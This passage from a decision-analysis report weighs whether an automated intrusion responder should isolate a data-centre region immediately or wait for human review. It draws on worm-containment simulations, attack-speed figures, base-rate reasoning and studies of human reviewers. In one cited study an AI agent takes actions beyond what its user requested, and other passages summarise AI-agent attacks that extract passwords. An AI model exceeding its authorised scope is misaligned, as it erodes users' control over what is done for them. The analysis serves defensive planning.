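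On the original curve, variable review times reduce the cost of waiting from $3.77m to $3.27m per alarm, still far above the $0.91m for acting at once. On the doubling curve, they make acting at once the cheaper choice, because waiting costs $0.58m per alarm if every review takes exactly 15 minutes but $1.08m if review times vary. Waiting is cheaper on that curve if reviews take a fixed time of up to 28 minutes, but exponentially distributed review times would have to average less than about 13 minutes. These figures assume that the analyst is equally accurate in short and long reviews, which the company would need to check.

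The sudden stop at $100m is crude, because a real infection slows down before it has reached everything. A smooth S-shaped curve with the same start, early growth rate and ceiling gives an expected harm of $5.3m, still slightly above the break-even harm of $4.7m.

The exponential distribution is an assumption that suits a review in which one unpredictable step, such as finding a manager, takes most of the time. If the five parts instead varied independently, each exponentially distributed with a mean of 3 minutes, short delays in some parts would often offset long delays in others. The average would still be 15 minutes, but the expected harm on the doubling curve would fall to $1.3m, and waiting would be the better choice.

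For the same reason, preventing the longest reviews can reduce harm more than speeding up ordinary ones. If a second analyst made sure that no review ran past 30 minutes, the average review time would fall only from 15 minutes to 13, but the expected harm on the doubling curve would fall from $6.8m to $1.5m.

### How fast a worm had to be contained

Damage that spreads while people respond was a problem before AI agents. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, and in January 2003 the Slammer worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. That year Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations in *Internet Quarantine* to work out how quickly a defence would have to react. They counted reaction time from the first infection, so it includes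 detection as well as the steps that follow an alarm.

The simulated internet had 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it found. Moore and colleagues ran each setting at least 100 times and recorded the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. They counted a defence as completely effective if that share stayed at or below 1% in 95% of runs.

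They compared two ways of containing the worm. Address blacklisting blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected, and it worked only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. Content filtering blocks the worm's code wherever it comes from, and it worked if the reaction took less than about two hours. Blacklisting has a 20-minute limit because an infected machine finds a vulnerable one about once in 11,900 tries, which takes 20 minutes at ten tries a second. Blocking each machine sooner than that usually stops it before it infects another.

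Faster worms left much less time to react. At 100 tries a second, blacklisting had to begin within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18, to limit the infection to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 tries a second, even filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic. During the Code-Red outbreak, human administrators had not routinely been able to intervene within 24 hours.

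These times don't transfer directly to the data centre, because AI agents can use stolen passwords and knowledge of the network instead of trying random addresses, but the difference between the two defences is still useful. Disabling stolen accounts one at a time resembles blacklisting, since the attack can spread from every account the analyst hasn't found yet, while isolating the region resembles filtering, because one action stops all spread to other regions. A company that chooses the milder measure, disabling accounts, may therefore have less time to decide.

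In the simulations, when the 100 largest internet providers filtered the worm, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm making 100 tries a second could still infect at least 18% of those machines through the remaining paths, however fast the providers reacted. Because a faster reaction would not prevent these infections, they do not belong in D(t). In the data centre, harm could spread in the same way through a forgotten link between two regions, so prompt isolation would prevent less of it than the company expects.

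Chance early in an outbreak also makes a large difference. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile was 80%, because some worms found targets sooner. Moore and colleagues used the 95th percentile, arguing that a system designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. That is sensible for an engineering requirement, but an expected-loss model needs the average damage across all outbreaks. Using the 95th percentile for D(t) would overstate the expected harm of waiting.

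### How fast attacks move now

Official bodies agree that attacks have become faster, but they give no timings. In its December warning, the FBI described AI-enabled attacks as "significantly faster than human enabled activity" and recommended automatic containment for this reason. CISA, which has responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, also reports greater speed and scale. According to Martin, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the statement the UK's NCSC issued on 24 November, describes the attackers' software as working faster than people and learning instantly from its failures, but it too lacks timings. Skinner adds that the FBI did not identify the government agencies attacked, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the timelines.

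The numbers come from companies that sell security products or cloud services. Columbus collects several of them:

| Whose data | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average "breakout time", from the first compromised machine to a second | 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report, 48 minutes in its 2025 report, and 29 minutes for criminal groups in its 2026 report |
| Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks | Time from entry to data theft in its fastest cases | 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier |
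| Mandiant, part of Google | Median time before the first intruder passes access to a second group | More than 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 |
| Amazon Web Services | Time one AI agent took to complete an attack on a decoy system in July 2026 | 12 minutes 42 seconds |

Breakout time is the closest of these measures to what the company needs. Mandiant's figure measures a transfer between criminal groups, and it has fallen partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. Unit 42's figure of 72 minutes covers its fastest cases, so it is a poor guide to typical ones. Amazon's figure comes from a decoy set up to be attacked, so it shows what an agent can do when nobody tries to stop it.

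The average breakout time in CrowdStrike's latest report was 29 minutes, and the fastest it has recorded was 27 seconds. The current average may well be lower, because the report predates the autumn's wave of AI-driven attacks. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in a September conference speech that "breakout time is over", but his company sells faster defences, so the speech is weak evidence of how much lower the average is.

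Intruders can reach a second machine before a review averaging 15 minutes ends, even though they take 29 minutes on average. If both times followed exponential distributions and started together, this would happen in 15/44, or 34%, of attacks. In practice the intruders would have a head start, because breakout time runs from the first compromise and the review begins only at the alarm.

One attack in CrowdStrike's October report gives a more useful timeline because it starts at a point where an alarm could have sounded. Security controls at an Argentine healthcare organisation blocked an AI agent's first attempt. The agent switched tactics 29 seconds later and targeted the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. Within another 17 minutes it had extracted five scrambled passwords. An analyst who always took 15 minutes from the first block would have finished just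 in time, but if review times were exponentially distributed with a 15-minute mean, 31% of reviews would still have been running. The theft is effectively a hard deadline, since isolating the server afterwards does not get the passwords back.

Other evidence on speed is mixed. Microsoft reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to find credentials, move through a network and remove data from days to minutes (Coker 2026, *Microsoft*). But Unit 42 has also described an AI-assisted attack on a large organisation's network that took nearly ten hours, still much faster than the weeks such work used to take (Abdullahi 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). If an alarm had sounded early in that attack, a 15-minute review might have added very little harm.

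### Measuring the curve on the company's own network

None of these figures gives the money lost per minute, which depends on how the company has laid out its network and what it stores there. To measure that, the company could release an automated attacker in a copy of one region, record when it reaches each system and estimate the cost of the harm it could do there. The FBI also recommends automated testing, because occasional tests by human specialists measure resilience only against attacks at human speed. The company should run the test many times, with isolation at different moments, and average the extra damage at each delay. The cost estimates will be rough because an attacker may not damage every system it reaches, so the company should check whether halving or doubling them would change its decision.

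The tests also have to run well past the average review time. Suppose the attacker has done $0.7m of damage after 15 minutes. Both a steady loss of about $47,000 a minute and the doubling curve fit that result. By minute 45, when 5% of exponentially distributed reviews are still running, the steady loss has reached $2.1m and the doubling curve $51m. The expected harm from waiting is $0.7m with the steady loss and $6.8m with the doubling curve. The company's break-even point lies between these two figures, so a test that stops after 15 minutes cannot show which policy is cheaper.

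## Estimating how often a rare threat occurs

The company can stage attacks on a copy of its network as often as it likes, but this won't show how often real intruders will attack. Its choice to act at once depends on its assumption of one attack a year, and a company that has never recorded an attack has very little to base that figure on.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of an alarm

Multiplying the odds of an attack by the alarm's likelihood ratio, as the company did to find its break-even base rate, is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The ratio stays at 950 whether attacks are common or rare, but the posterior probability changes enormously:

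| Base rate | Attacks a year | Posterior probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 45,000 | 0.22 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.095% |

A better detector can make up for a low base rate, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. If the responder caught every attack instead of 95% of them, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 950 to 1,000. Halving its false-positive rate instead would double the ratio to 1,900.

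Further evidence multiplies the odds again. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a second warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the posterior from 0.94% to 16%. This calculation is valid only if the two signs are independent. If an overnight migration tends to produce both at once, the second adds much less evidence.

### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

Axelsson (2000) used Bayes' rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore the base rate when judging what a test result means.

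Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who also has other duties. The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. If ten records make one event, the detector screens 100,000 events a day.

If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 100,000, it raises about three alarms a day, and 66% of them are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms are real. But if it wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, the same rate as the data-centre company's responder, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion.

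A responder that acted on every alarm at this site would cause 100 needless disruptions a day. Human review is hardly better, since checking a day's 102 alarms at 15 minutes each would take more than 25 hours. Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring alarms well before that point. Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, he thought most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, although he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

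The data-centre company screens far fewer events and has only about 11 alarms a year, which is a manageable number. Its break-even posterior is 2.1%, almost exactly the share of real alarms at which Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms any more. An alarm can therefore be too unreliable to hold a person's attention but still nearly reliable enough to justify automatic action, if delay costs far more than a false shutdown.

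Axelsson compared published tests of detectors with his target and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the target. He called his own probabilities subjective and noted that he had treated all intrusions as one kind. He also doubted that attacks would grow as fast as log data. If they don't, the base rate will fall over time. The rise in AI-driven attacks in autumn 2026 pushes the rate up, but customers' own AI agents may be adding harmless events just as quickly.

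The base rate also depends on what counts as an event. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, warn that their simple detector appears to have a lower false-positive rate than a more sophisticated one only because they counted every program that ran, while the other detector's designers counted only the programs under attack. A company can avoid this confusion by working with yearly totals, because the share of a year's alarms that are real stays the same however finely the company divides its traffic.

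### What a clean record proves

Suppose the company has screened 30,000 events in three years without an attack. If the base rate is p, the probability of seeing no attack in n events is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper 95% bound on the rate of an event that has not yet happened. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

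For the company, 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000. Three years without an attack are therefore barely enough to cast doubt on a rate of one attack a year. They are almost no evidence against the break-even rate of 1 in 45,000, because about half of all companies facing that rate would have three such years by luck. The company would need about 134,000 events without an attack to bring the bound down to the break-even rate. That would take more than 13 years, and by then the attackers of the first few years would be a poor guide to the present. Ten similar companies that pooled their records could reach the total in 16 months, if they do face similar risks.

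A record can also show no attacks because nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no harms to check how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for them. If the company would have noticed only half of the attacks on it, its 30,000 events count as only 15,000, and the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. Nuclear early warning is an extreme case, with decades of alarms and no real missile attack to compare them with.

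The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) describe one author's baby daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The test was new, and all 13,000 previous results had been negative. Casey certainly had the disorder if the test never gave false positives, but the probability was only 1.7% if the false-positive rate was at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000. The cautious assumption about the test's errors therefore gave the most reassuring result. Smith and colleagues instead started from an expected false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which the 13,000 negative results lowered to 1 in 14,000, and calculated a 5.3% probability that Casey had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy.

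The company would make the same mistake if it put 1 in 10,000 into its formulas because that was the highest rate consistent with its record. It would then be too ready to cut off its customers, even though the high rate looks cautious about attacks. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for being "candid" instead. They would start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the company believed about the base rate before seeing its record. They would then update the prior with the record and use the mean of the updated distribution.

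The choice of prior matters a great deal when the record contains no attacks. Two standard priors are meant to express ignorance. The uniform prior treats every base rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as having already seen one attack in two events. The Jeffreys prior has the effect of half an attack in one event. After 30,000 events without an attack, the mean estimate of the base rate is 1 in 30,000 with the uniform prior and 1 in 60,000 with the Jeffreys prior. The break-even rate lies between them, so the company would act at once if it used the uniform prior and wait if it used the Jeffreys prior.

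Winkler and colleagues found similar disagreements in medical examples and concluded that such priors are not really uninformative. Both priors assign a 50% probability to base rates above 50%, which no data centre operator would believe. The company should use what it knows, even though the estimate will then visibly depend on judgement.

### Why the mean decides

Under any fixed policy, the expected loss per event is linear in p, provided that the losses from an attack and from a harmless event don't depend on p. If we leave out attacks that raise no alarm, acting at once costs $1,000 × (1 − p) per event, and waiting costs $40.3m × p + $100 × (1 − p). Because both are linear, averaging the loss over several values of p gives the same result as calculating it at the average p. A company that is unsure of its base rate can therefore choose between the two policies using only the mean. Howard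 (1988) reached the same rule in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using the example of nuclear power plant failure. He concluded that the probability to use for a single occurrence is the mean of the possible values, rather than the median.

The mean can be far from the likeliest value. Suppose the company decides that its quiet years are no guide to the coming one, because attackers' tools have changed. It gives a 90% probability to a base rate of 1 in a million, about one attack a century, and 10% to a rate of 1 in 2,000, or five attacks a year. The mean is

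0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.0000509

or about 1 in 20,000. This is above the break-even rate, so the machine should act, even though the company is 90% sure of a rate at which it should wait.

Waiting saves $8.6m a year if the low rate is correct, but costs an extra $192m a year if the high rate is correct. Weighted by the probability of each rate, the saving is $7.7m and the extra cost is $19.2m.

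The company should average the base rates before it applies Bayes' rule, rather than average the posteriors. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is 0.095% at the low base rate and 32% at the high one. The weighted average of these posteriors is 3.3%, but the correct posterior is 4.6%, because an alarm is slightly more likely when attacks are common and so shifts some weight towards the high rate.

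An obvious objection is that the 10% is made up. If the company had chosen 4%, the mean would have been about 1 in 48,000 and it should have waited. The same is true if it had kept the 10% but set the high rate at 1 in 5,000. Nobody has evidence that could favor one of these guesses over the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, similarly object that estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are speculation presented as numbers.

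The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise mean, but the company still has to choose a setting for its responder. If it makes the responder wait, it is in effect assuming that the mean is below 1 in 45,000. It can at least ask whether the probability of five attacks a year is above or below 4.3%, the point at which the two policies cost the same. People may be able to answer that even if they can't defend a particular number. If they can't answer it either, the company can't use the model to settle the choice and should say so.

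The mean is also enough only for choosing between fixed policies, because how soon the company should reconsider depends on the whole distribution. Under the 90:10 belief, the mean would drop below break-even after fewer than ten weeks without an attack, because at a rate of five a year, one would probably have happened by then. If the company's belief were instead equivalent to having seen one attack in 20,000 events, the mean would start in almost the same place but take about two and a half years without an attack to drop below break-even.

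### Other sources of an estimate

**Precursors and near misses.** The company may see many small break-ins that stop at a single account. If it has 40 a year and 1 in 200 would spread through the region, it should expect an attack every five years. But the company can't get the 1 in 200 from its own record. With 120 small break-ins in three years and none that spread, the upper bound on the share that spread is 3/120, or 2.5%. At 40 break-ins a year, that allows up to one attack a year, which is the bound the company already had. Counting precursors helps only if the company can estimate the share from other evidence, such as other companies' incidents or staged attacks. The count also misses attackers who skip the usual early steps.

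A reference class is a group of similar cases whose frequency serves as a starting estimate. The company might use all cloud providers or all firms of its size. It should not use a list of this autumn's victims, which leaves out everyone who was not attacked. The choice of class can matter more than the data within it. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction by 2070, and different ways of choosing and combining classes gave answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the data-centre company, even a much narrower range would include some estimates that favour one policy and some that favour the other.

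**Expert forecasts.** Smith and colleagues suggest asking experts to choose between bets, such as one on heads in a coin toss and one on a rate being below 1 in 1,000. This produces numbers from people who dislike giving them, but the numbers are hard to check. After one quiet year, a forecast of an attack every five years and a forecast of one every fifty years both look sensible.

How the company combines forecasts can also change its decision. If one expert says 1 in 4,000 and another says 1 in a million, the ordinary average is about 1 in 8,000, which favours acting. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 1 in 63,000, which favours waiting. If the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the ordinary average. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody needs to resolve the disagreement if the experts' separate estimates all lead to the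 same action.

**Updating during a crisis.** Suppose the company has estimated the rate of attacks at 1 in 100,000 and then learns of a wave of attacks on similar firms. If this makes an attack ten times as likely, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000 and the company should switch to acting at once. But a crisis also changes harmless traffic, because worried customers replace their passwords, install urgent patches and hire people to test their defences. If this also makes false alarms five times as common, the posterior is only 1.9% and the company should still wait. The company also risks counting the same evidence repeatedly, since three agencies' warnings may all describe one attack.

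### Opponents who respond to the policy

All of these methods assume that the rate is stable. A genetic disorder doesn't become rarer because a hospital buys a better test, but attackers may go elsewhere when a company improves its defences. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, therefore count deterrence as part of a detector's value. *When Hackers Err* points out that attackers also make mistakes when they choose targets. How often a company is attacked therefore depends partly on how it looks from outside.

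A base rate measured under one policy can be wrong for another. Suppose intruders attack the company once in ten years while it isolates regions immediately, because they gain so little, but would attack once a year if it waited. An analyst who uses the observed rate of 1 in 100,000 will calculate that waiting costs $5m a year, against $10m for acting. If the company then switches to waiting, attacks become more frequent and the actual cost is $41m a year. The correct comparison uses a separate base rate for each policy.

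Game theory can model the attackers' choices as well as the firm's. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared this approach with ordinary decision theory, which takes the attack rate as fixed. In their model, firms usually lost less with game theory, because decision theory often made detectors too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But decision theory did as well or better when the firm and its opponents chose simultaneously and the two methods produced similar settings. Using game theory also requires estimating what each kind of attacker gains and loses, which is even harder than estimating the frequency of attacks.

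Attackers may also provoke false alarms. If they know that every alarm takes a region offline, they could cause outages this way. Cárdenas and colleagues include provoked alarms in their model, along with changes in the frequency of attacks and attempts to avoid detection. If the analyst handles provoked alarms just as well as ordinary ones, each costs the company $1m when the responder acts at once and $0.1m on average when it waits. Acting at once normally saves the company $31m a year, so about 35 provoked alarms a year, or one every ten days, would cancel the saving.

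A company can choose the policy that does best against the worst opponent it considers plausible. Cárdenas and colleagues tried this on a simple detector that flags programs with unusually long inputs. They set the loss at 850 units for a missed attack and 100 for a false alarm. The threshold that did best on the evaluation data had an expected loss of 0.028 per program run. On data from other weeks, its loss rose to 0.069 because the detector missed more attacks and raised more false alarms, even though attacks were less than half as common. The researchers then chose a threshold assuming that 10% of attacks would escape detection and that false alarms would become slightly more frequent. Its loss in the later test was 0.027, well below their calculated worst case of 0.052.

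This is a single demonstration on simulated data, and Cárdenas and colleagues used the weeks when the detector performed very well as the evaluation period. They acknowledge that a worst-case design can be too pessimistic if the worst case never happens. Still, the demonstration shows that a lower attack rate does not necessarily reduce loss when the detector's error rates also change.

### Waiting for more signals

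When the base rate is low, a single alarm is weak evidence, so it can be worth watching a little longer before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, INFORMS Journal on Computing, 2008) works out how long to wait after an intrusion signal. It starts from the premise that very few users are hackers, so acting on every signal produces costly false alarms, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

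They calculated the best waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of actions under uncertainty by taking later choices into account. Because the resulting policy is often hard to implement, they also derived a "myopic" policy, which plans less far ahead. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best policy and outperformed rules that companies often use, including a Bayes policy and "m-strike" policies, which respond after a fixed number of signals.

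The data-centre company could apply the idea without involving a person. Suppose the responder can run a second, independent check that takes one minute, confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If it isolates the region only after a confirmation, and nobody follows up the other alarms, the expected loss at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 is $0.17m per alarm, compared with $0.99m for acting at once and $0.50m for waiting for the analyst. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss with the second check rises to $1.17m, more than the $0.91m for acting at once, because the attacks it misses are now too common. Waiting for more evidence is therefore worthwhile when attacks are rare and the evidence arrives quickly.

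Later work extends the problem to sequences of defensive actions. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies* (2021) treats the timing of a response as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender decides at each step whether to act or keep watching. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that, even with perfect detectors, it can be better to rely on occasional system resets than to respond halfway through an intrusion, depending on how the attack develops and how well the responses work. For example, the company might reset its servers on a schedule, which would remove some intruders without any alarm.

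### The cost of choosing under the wrong base rate

Regret is the extra loss from the chosen policy compared with the better policy at the true base rate. For the company, the regret from acting at once can't exceed about $9m a year, even if no attack ever comes, because the responder raises only ten false alarms and the analyst would have approved one of them. The regret from waiting grows as attacks become more frequent. A company that knows only that attacks come between once a century and five times a year therefore has a reason to act at once that doesn't depend on how it weights those rates.

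That reason no longer holds if opponents provoke false alarms or if one false shutdown could cost far more than $1m. Intermediate measures such as a temporary hold may also do better than either policy over part of the range. The table shows yearly figures for 10,000 events and omits attacks that raise no alarm.

| True base rate | Loss from acting at once | Loss from waiting | Regret from acting at once | Regret from waiting |
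|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10.0m | $1.4m | $8.6m | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10.0m | $5.0m | $5.0m | $0 |
| 1 in 45,000 | $10.0m | $9.9m | Under $0.1m | $0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $10.0m | $21.1m | $0 | $11.1m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10.0m | $41.3m | $0 | $31.3m |
| 1 in 2,000 | $10.0m | $202.3m | $0 | $192.3m |

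## Measuring what the human reviewer adds

The losses from waiting in that table are all calculated for an analyst who dismisses 5% of real attacks and approves 10% of false alarms. The evidence for these two rates is no better than the evidence for the base rate, and the company's choice can depend on them just as much.

The value of a review is its benefit minus its cost, the two sides of the earlier break-even equation:

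V = (1 − q)(1 − f)C − qmL − q(1 − m)D(t)

The three terms are the losses avoided by preventing false shutdowns, the losses from wrongly dismissing attacks, and the losses from delay. For the company, these are $0.82m, $0.43m and $3.24m per review, so each review has a net cost of about $2.9m. An instant review would cause no losses from delay and would be worth $0.39m.

If the analyst misses 10% of real attacks instead of 5%, the dismissed attacks cost $0.87m per alarm, more than the $0.82m the analyst saves by preventing false shutdowns. This analyst does worse than the machine even with an instant answer. In 100 alarms, the analyst prevents about 82 false shutdowns and dismisses about 0.9 real attacks. The break-even miss rate for an instant review is 9.5%.

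The miss rate matters less when attacks are rarer. If there is one attack in ten years, an analyst who takes 15 minutes and misses 10% of attacks is still worth $0.46m per alarm.

### Testing the analyst on the right cases

A detector has already wrongly flagged the harmless events that reach the analyst, so they are probably harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary traffic. A test on a random sample of events would therefore overstate the analyst's accuracy.

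The company also needs to measure error and delay in the same drill. An analyst who takes an hour and phones everyone may miss almost nothing, but the company can't combine that miss rate with the harm caused by a 15-minute delay.

The proportion of attacks in the test should also match the posterior, 8.7%, because the responder has already screened out most harmless events. This makes a realistic test very slow. An analyst would have to catch about 30 staged attacks in a row before the company could rule out a miss rate of 9.5% with 95% confidence. At the realistic proportion, those attacks would be mixed with more than 300 false alarms, and the company has only about 11 alarms a year. It could stage attacks more densely, but people search differently when targets are common.

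### Why people miss rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images for targets missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how this happens in X-ray searches of baggage, where people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when targets are rare.

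Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from other things) from the criterion (how much evidence a person demands before reporting a target). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent". Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

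Expertise did not reliably reduce the shift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although difficult images may explain some of the misses. The email experiment in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is closer to the data centre case. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

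A change of criterion could reverse the value of the company's analyst. Suppose the analyst's sensitivity stays the same but their miss rate rises from 5% to 30%. Under the standard model, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence, their false-positive rate falls from 10% to 0.8%. An instant review then goes from a gain of $0.39m to a loss of $1.70m. The analyst would approve hardly any false alarms, so a manager who saw only a quiet year's records might think the analyst had improved.

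This bias is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

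The company should accept the extra false alarms. At its posterior, one percentage point of misses costs as much as 9.5 points of false approvals, so bursts of staged attacks would be worthwhile unless they made the analyst much too ready to isolate. Feedback on ordinary alarms may make the analyst less ready to isolate. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved further when people learned the right answer after every trial, probably because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there.

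### Approving what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the data centre, this bias would mostly raise f, the share of false alarms that the analyst approves. The bias could also raise m if the machine labels a real attack "probably harmless".

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed about 40% of these. Another group first wrote rules to allow, ask about or never permit each type of action. They mostly chose "ask" and saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18), but this did not make them more careful, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions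 that reached them. A trained analyst should do better, but attacks are far rarer among the company's alarms than excessive actions were in the experiment.

Better displays may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check the work of an agent that browses the web. In one task, comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display in a later study helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

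People can also give a machine too little weight. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. Showing the recommendation raised agreement with it from 70% to 75.5% but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The company could copy this method by randomly hiding the responder's confidence score from its analyst during drills and comparing the decisions made with and without it.

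### When the analyst and the machine make the same mistakes

Separate error rates can greatly exaggerate the value of a second opinion. Suppose 1% of harmless events are look-alikes, such as an overnight migration that resembles an intrusion. The responder and a new analyst, who sees only the responder's evidence, have these false-positive rates:

| Harmless event | Responder | New analyst |
|---|---|---|
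| Look-alike (1% of harmless events) | 9% | 50% |
| Other (99%) | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| All harmless events | 0.1% | 1% |

If their errors were independent, the analyst would approve 1% of the responder's false alarms. But look-alikes cause 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 of the responder's false-positive rate of about 0.001, so they make up 90% of its false alarms. The analyst therefore approves

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.45

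or 45% of them. If the analyst dismisses 5% of flagged attacks, the value of an instant review is about $0.07m per alarm instead of the $0.47m that independence would suggest. The analyst's approval also means much less. With independent errors, 90% of approved alarms would be real, but here only 17% are.

Dependence also has a benefit, because an analyst whose judgments resemble the responder's will seldom dismiss an attack that the responder caught. But an analyst who always agrees with the responder adds only delay, so the most useful analyst is one who has different evidence from the responder.

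### Combining the two in a fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested several ways of sharing decisions between people and a machine. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, earning 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a larger prize. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used 1,501 people's answers to predict which arrangements would work best, then tested five arrangements on new participants.

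| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| Person, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person with its assessment | 74.9% |

People helped by the AI did slightly worse than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was uncertain. The best arrangement left a statement to a person only if the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true fell between 33% and 69%. Showing the person the AI's assessment in those cases had almost no benefit.

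Human and AI assessments were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. This may be partly because participants could search the web and the AI could not. If an analyst read only the responder's summary, their assessments would probably correlate much more strongly with the responder's.

People added less as the AI improved. Using the same data on human accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model of mid-2026. The AI alone was right 86.4% of the time. Giving people the 13.9% of statements on which they should do better than the AI raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and having a person decide every case lowered it to 83.0%.

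These results treat a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" as equally bad and don't account for time. The company can't use the 33% to 69% range, because a system built to maximise accuracy would dismiss an alarm with an 8.7% chance of being real. It can still follow the same method by measuring human performance at each level of machine confidence and then applying its own losses.

### How the cost ratio changes who should decide

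Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the losses from false positives and false negatives in bail decisions. A false positive meant demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and a false negative meant releasing someone without cash bail who then missed court or committed a crime. When the aim was to prevent missed court dates, the judge was preferable to the algorithm if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the evidence was ambiguous, and it did not favour the algorithm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

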